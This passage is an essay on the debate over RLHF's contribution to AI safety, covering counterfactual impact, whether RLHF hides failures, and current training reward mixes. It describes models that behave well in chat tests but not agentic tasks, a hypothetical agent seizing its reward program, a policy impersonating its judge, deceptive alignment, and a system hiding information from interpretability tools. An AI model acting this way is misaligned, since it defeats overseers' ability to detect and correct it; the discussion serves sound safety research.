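If companies would have built RLHF anyway, safety researchers deserve less blame for its harms and less credit for its benefits. One reader of Cotra's post suggested that safety researchers leave RLHF to the people building products, who needed it anyway, and work on the problems it wouldn't solve. Christiano answered that having RLHF earlier let researchers start on the next step sooner. It also gave companies a cleaner method than the likely alternatives, with a reward they could change. But debate and similar methods did not work well with models the size of GPT-3, so he found one objection to his work especially compelling, which was that he could have waited for others to build RLHF and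 spent the time on ideas that work with smaller models.

Another alignment researcher doubted that companies would have stayed with automated rewards for long, because a model trained only on them might have had problems obvious enough to make companies switch to human ratings. If so, research on human feedback affected when companies switched more than whether they did.

### Whether RLHF hides problems

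RLHF discourages behaviour that looks bad to a rater, so it may leave behaviour that looks fine but isn't. Critics worried that companies would then see no need for a deeper solution, and that products that seemed well behaved would make it harder to persuade people that powerful models are dangerous.

Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF to see the problems it hid. He also doubted that leaving problems visible would push companies into finding a deep solution, since cruder methods could fix most of them. Another researcher thought that a small amount of RLHF was enough to make a model look aligned, so safety researchers could not have prevented models from looking aligned by refusing to work on RLHF.

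MacDiarmid and colleagues' misaligned model is the clearest evidence for the critics, since RLHF safety training fixed its behaviour in chat-like tests but not in agentic tasks. A company that tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. But the researchers found the remaining misbehaviour by testing agentic tasks too, which supports Christiano's view that people can study such failures if they look for them.

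Christiano thought RLHF would also help researchers produce realistic examples of the failures they feared, such as a model misleading its overseer. One critic objected that such demonstrations can make AI more capable. He imagined researchers training an agent in an environment that contains the program calculating its reward. They punish the agent whenever it gets close to tampering with the program, and it learns to stay away. They then reward it for exploring as well. It gets better at both tasks for a long time, then suddenly takes over the program and gives itself a very high reward. The experiment demonstrates a danger, but it also shows that rewarding exploration makes an agent more capable. Christiano thought a useful experiment needed no new capability, because researchers only had to put a weak system in a situation where it had the same motive to betray its overseers that a strong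 system might have.

### Whether the first step leads anywhere

Critics argued that if no method based on people judging AI can make very capable systems safe, then getting RLHF to work was a first step in the wrong direction. They added that the work distracted people from this problem and weakened what should have been a consensus about it. Christiano accepted the logic but thought people could fundamentally improve RLHF.

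In a debate with Christiano in December 2022, one critic argued that safety methods would stop working when a system left the laboratory. For instance, a system that kept notes on the internet could store important information outside its own network, where tools for reading the network's internals would miss it. Laboratory tests would then give researchers little useful warning. Christiano replied that researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in advance and measure whether their remedies worked. He thought there was a better than even chance that they could also study deceptive alignment in advance, if it turned out to be a real problem.

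He was right about reward hacking, at least for today's models. Kenton and colleagues saw a policy learn to impersonate its judge, then tested a remedy and measured how much it helped. They could measure this because the maths problems had known answers. The critic worried about systems whose work nobody can check in that way, which the experiment doesn't address.

### What developers train on now

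Human feedback was the main source of reward for InstructGPT in 2022. Since then, several developers have described a different mix:

| Model | Reward for work a program can check | Reward for other work | Human contribution described |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Reward model trained on human rankings | The same reward model | Example answers and rankings |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Answer keys and tests | Reward models, with an AI judge's comparisons for helpfulness | Annotation to create examples |
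| GLM-5 (2026) | Automatic judges and tests | Fixed rules, reward models and language-model evaluations | Answers written by experts |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Rules and test cases | The policy's own judgments against written criteria | A minimal set of annotations |

Even DeepSeek-R1's final stage used preference rewards in less than a quarter of its training steps. But nobody can calculate an industry-wide percentage from these accounts. The three recent models come from Chinese companies that publish their methods. The leading American companies still value human preference data, but they say much less about how they train.

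The move away from automated rewards was partly temporary. Companies returned to them once models were good enough at maths and code to learn from automated checks of their answers, and AI models took over much of the remaining judging. Christiano said that he and his colleagues had already discussed the possibility that models would one day predict human judgments well enough to make new human data unnecessary.

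Companies still did not return to the plan Cotra had warned about, of training on automated rewards and waiting for helpfulness to appear. DeepSeek and Z.ai trained all three recent models in the table against some judge of quality. Early RLHF research may have helped establish this practice, but companies had a strong commercial reason to adopt it anyway. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained only on checkable rewards, often wrote answers that were hard to read, which would have made it a poor product.

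The research may also have done harm in a way that Christiano and Habryka did not discuss. RLVR can use the same training loop as RLHF, with a checker in place of the reward model. The OpenAI team that first applied RLHF to language models had to build much of the infrastructure for this kind of training. Research meant to move companies towards human judgment therefore probably made it easier to train language models on automated rewards. Christiano could reply that companies would have built this infrastructure anyway, but then the research would also deserve less credit for RLHF.
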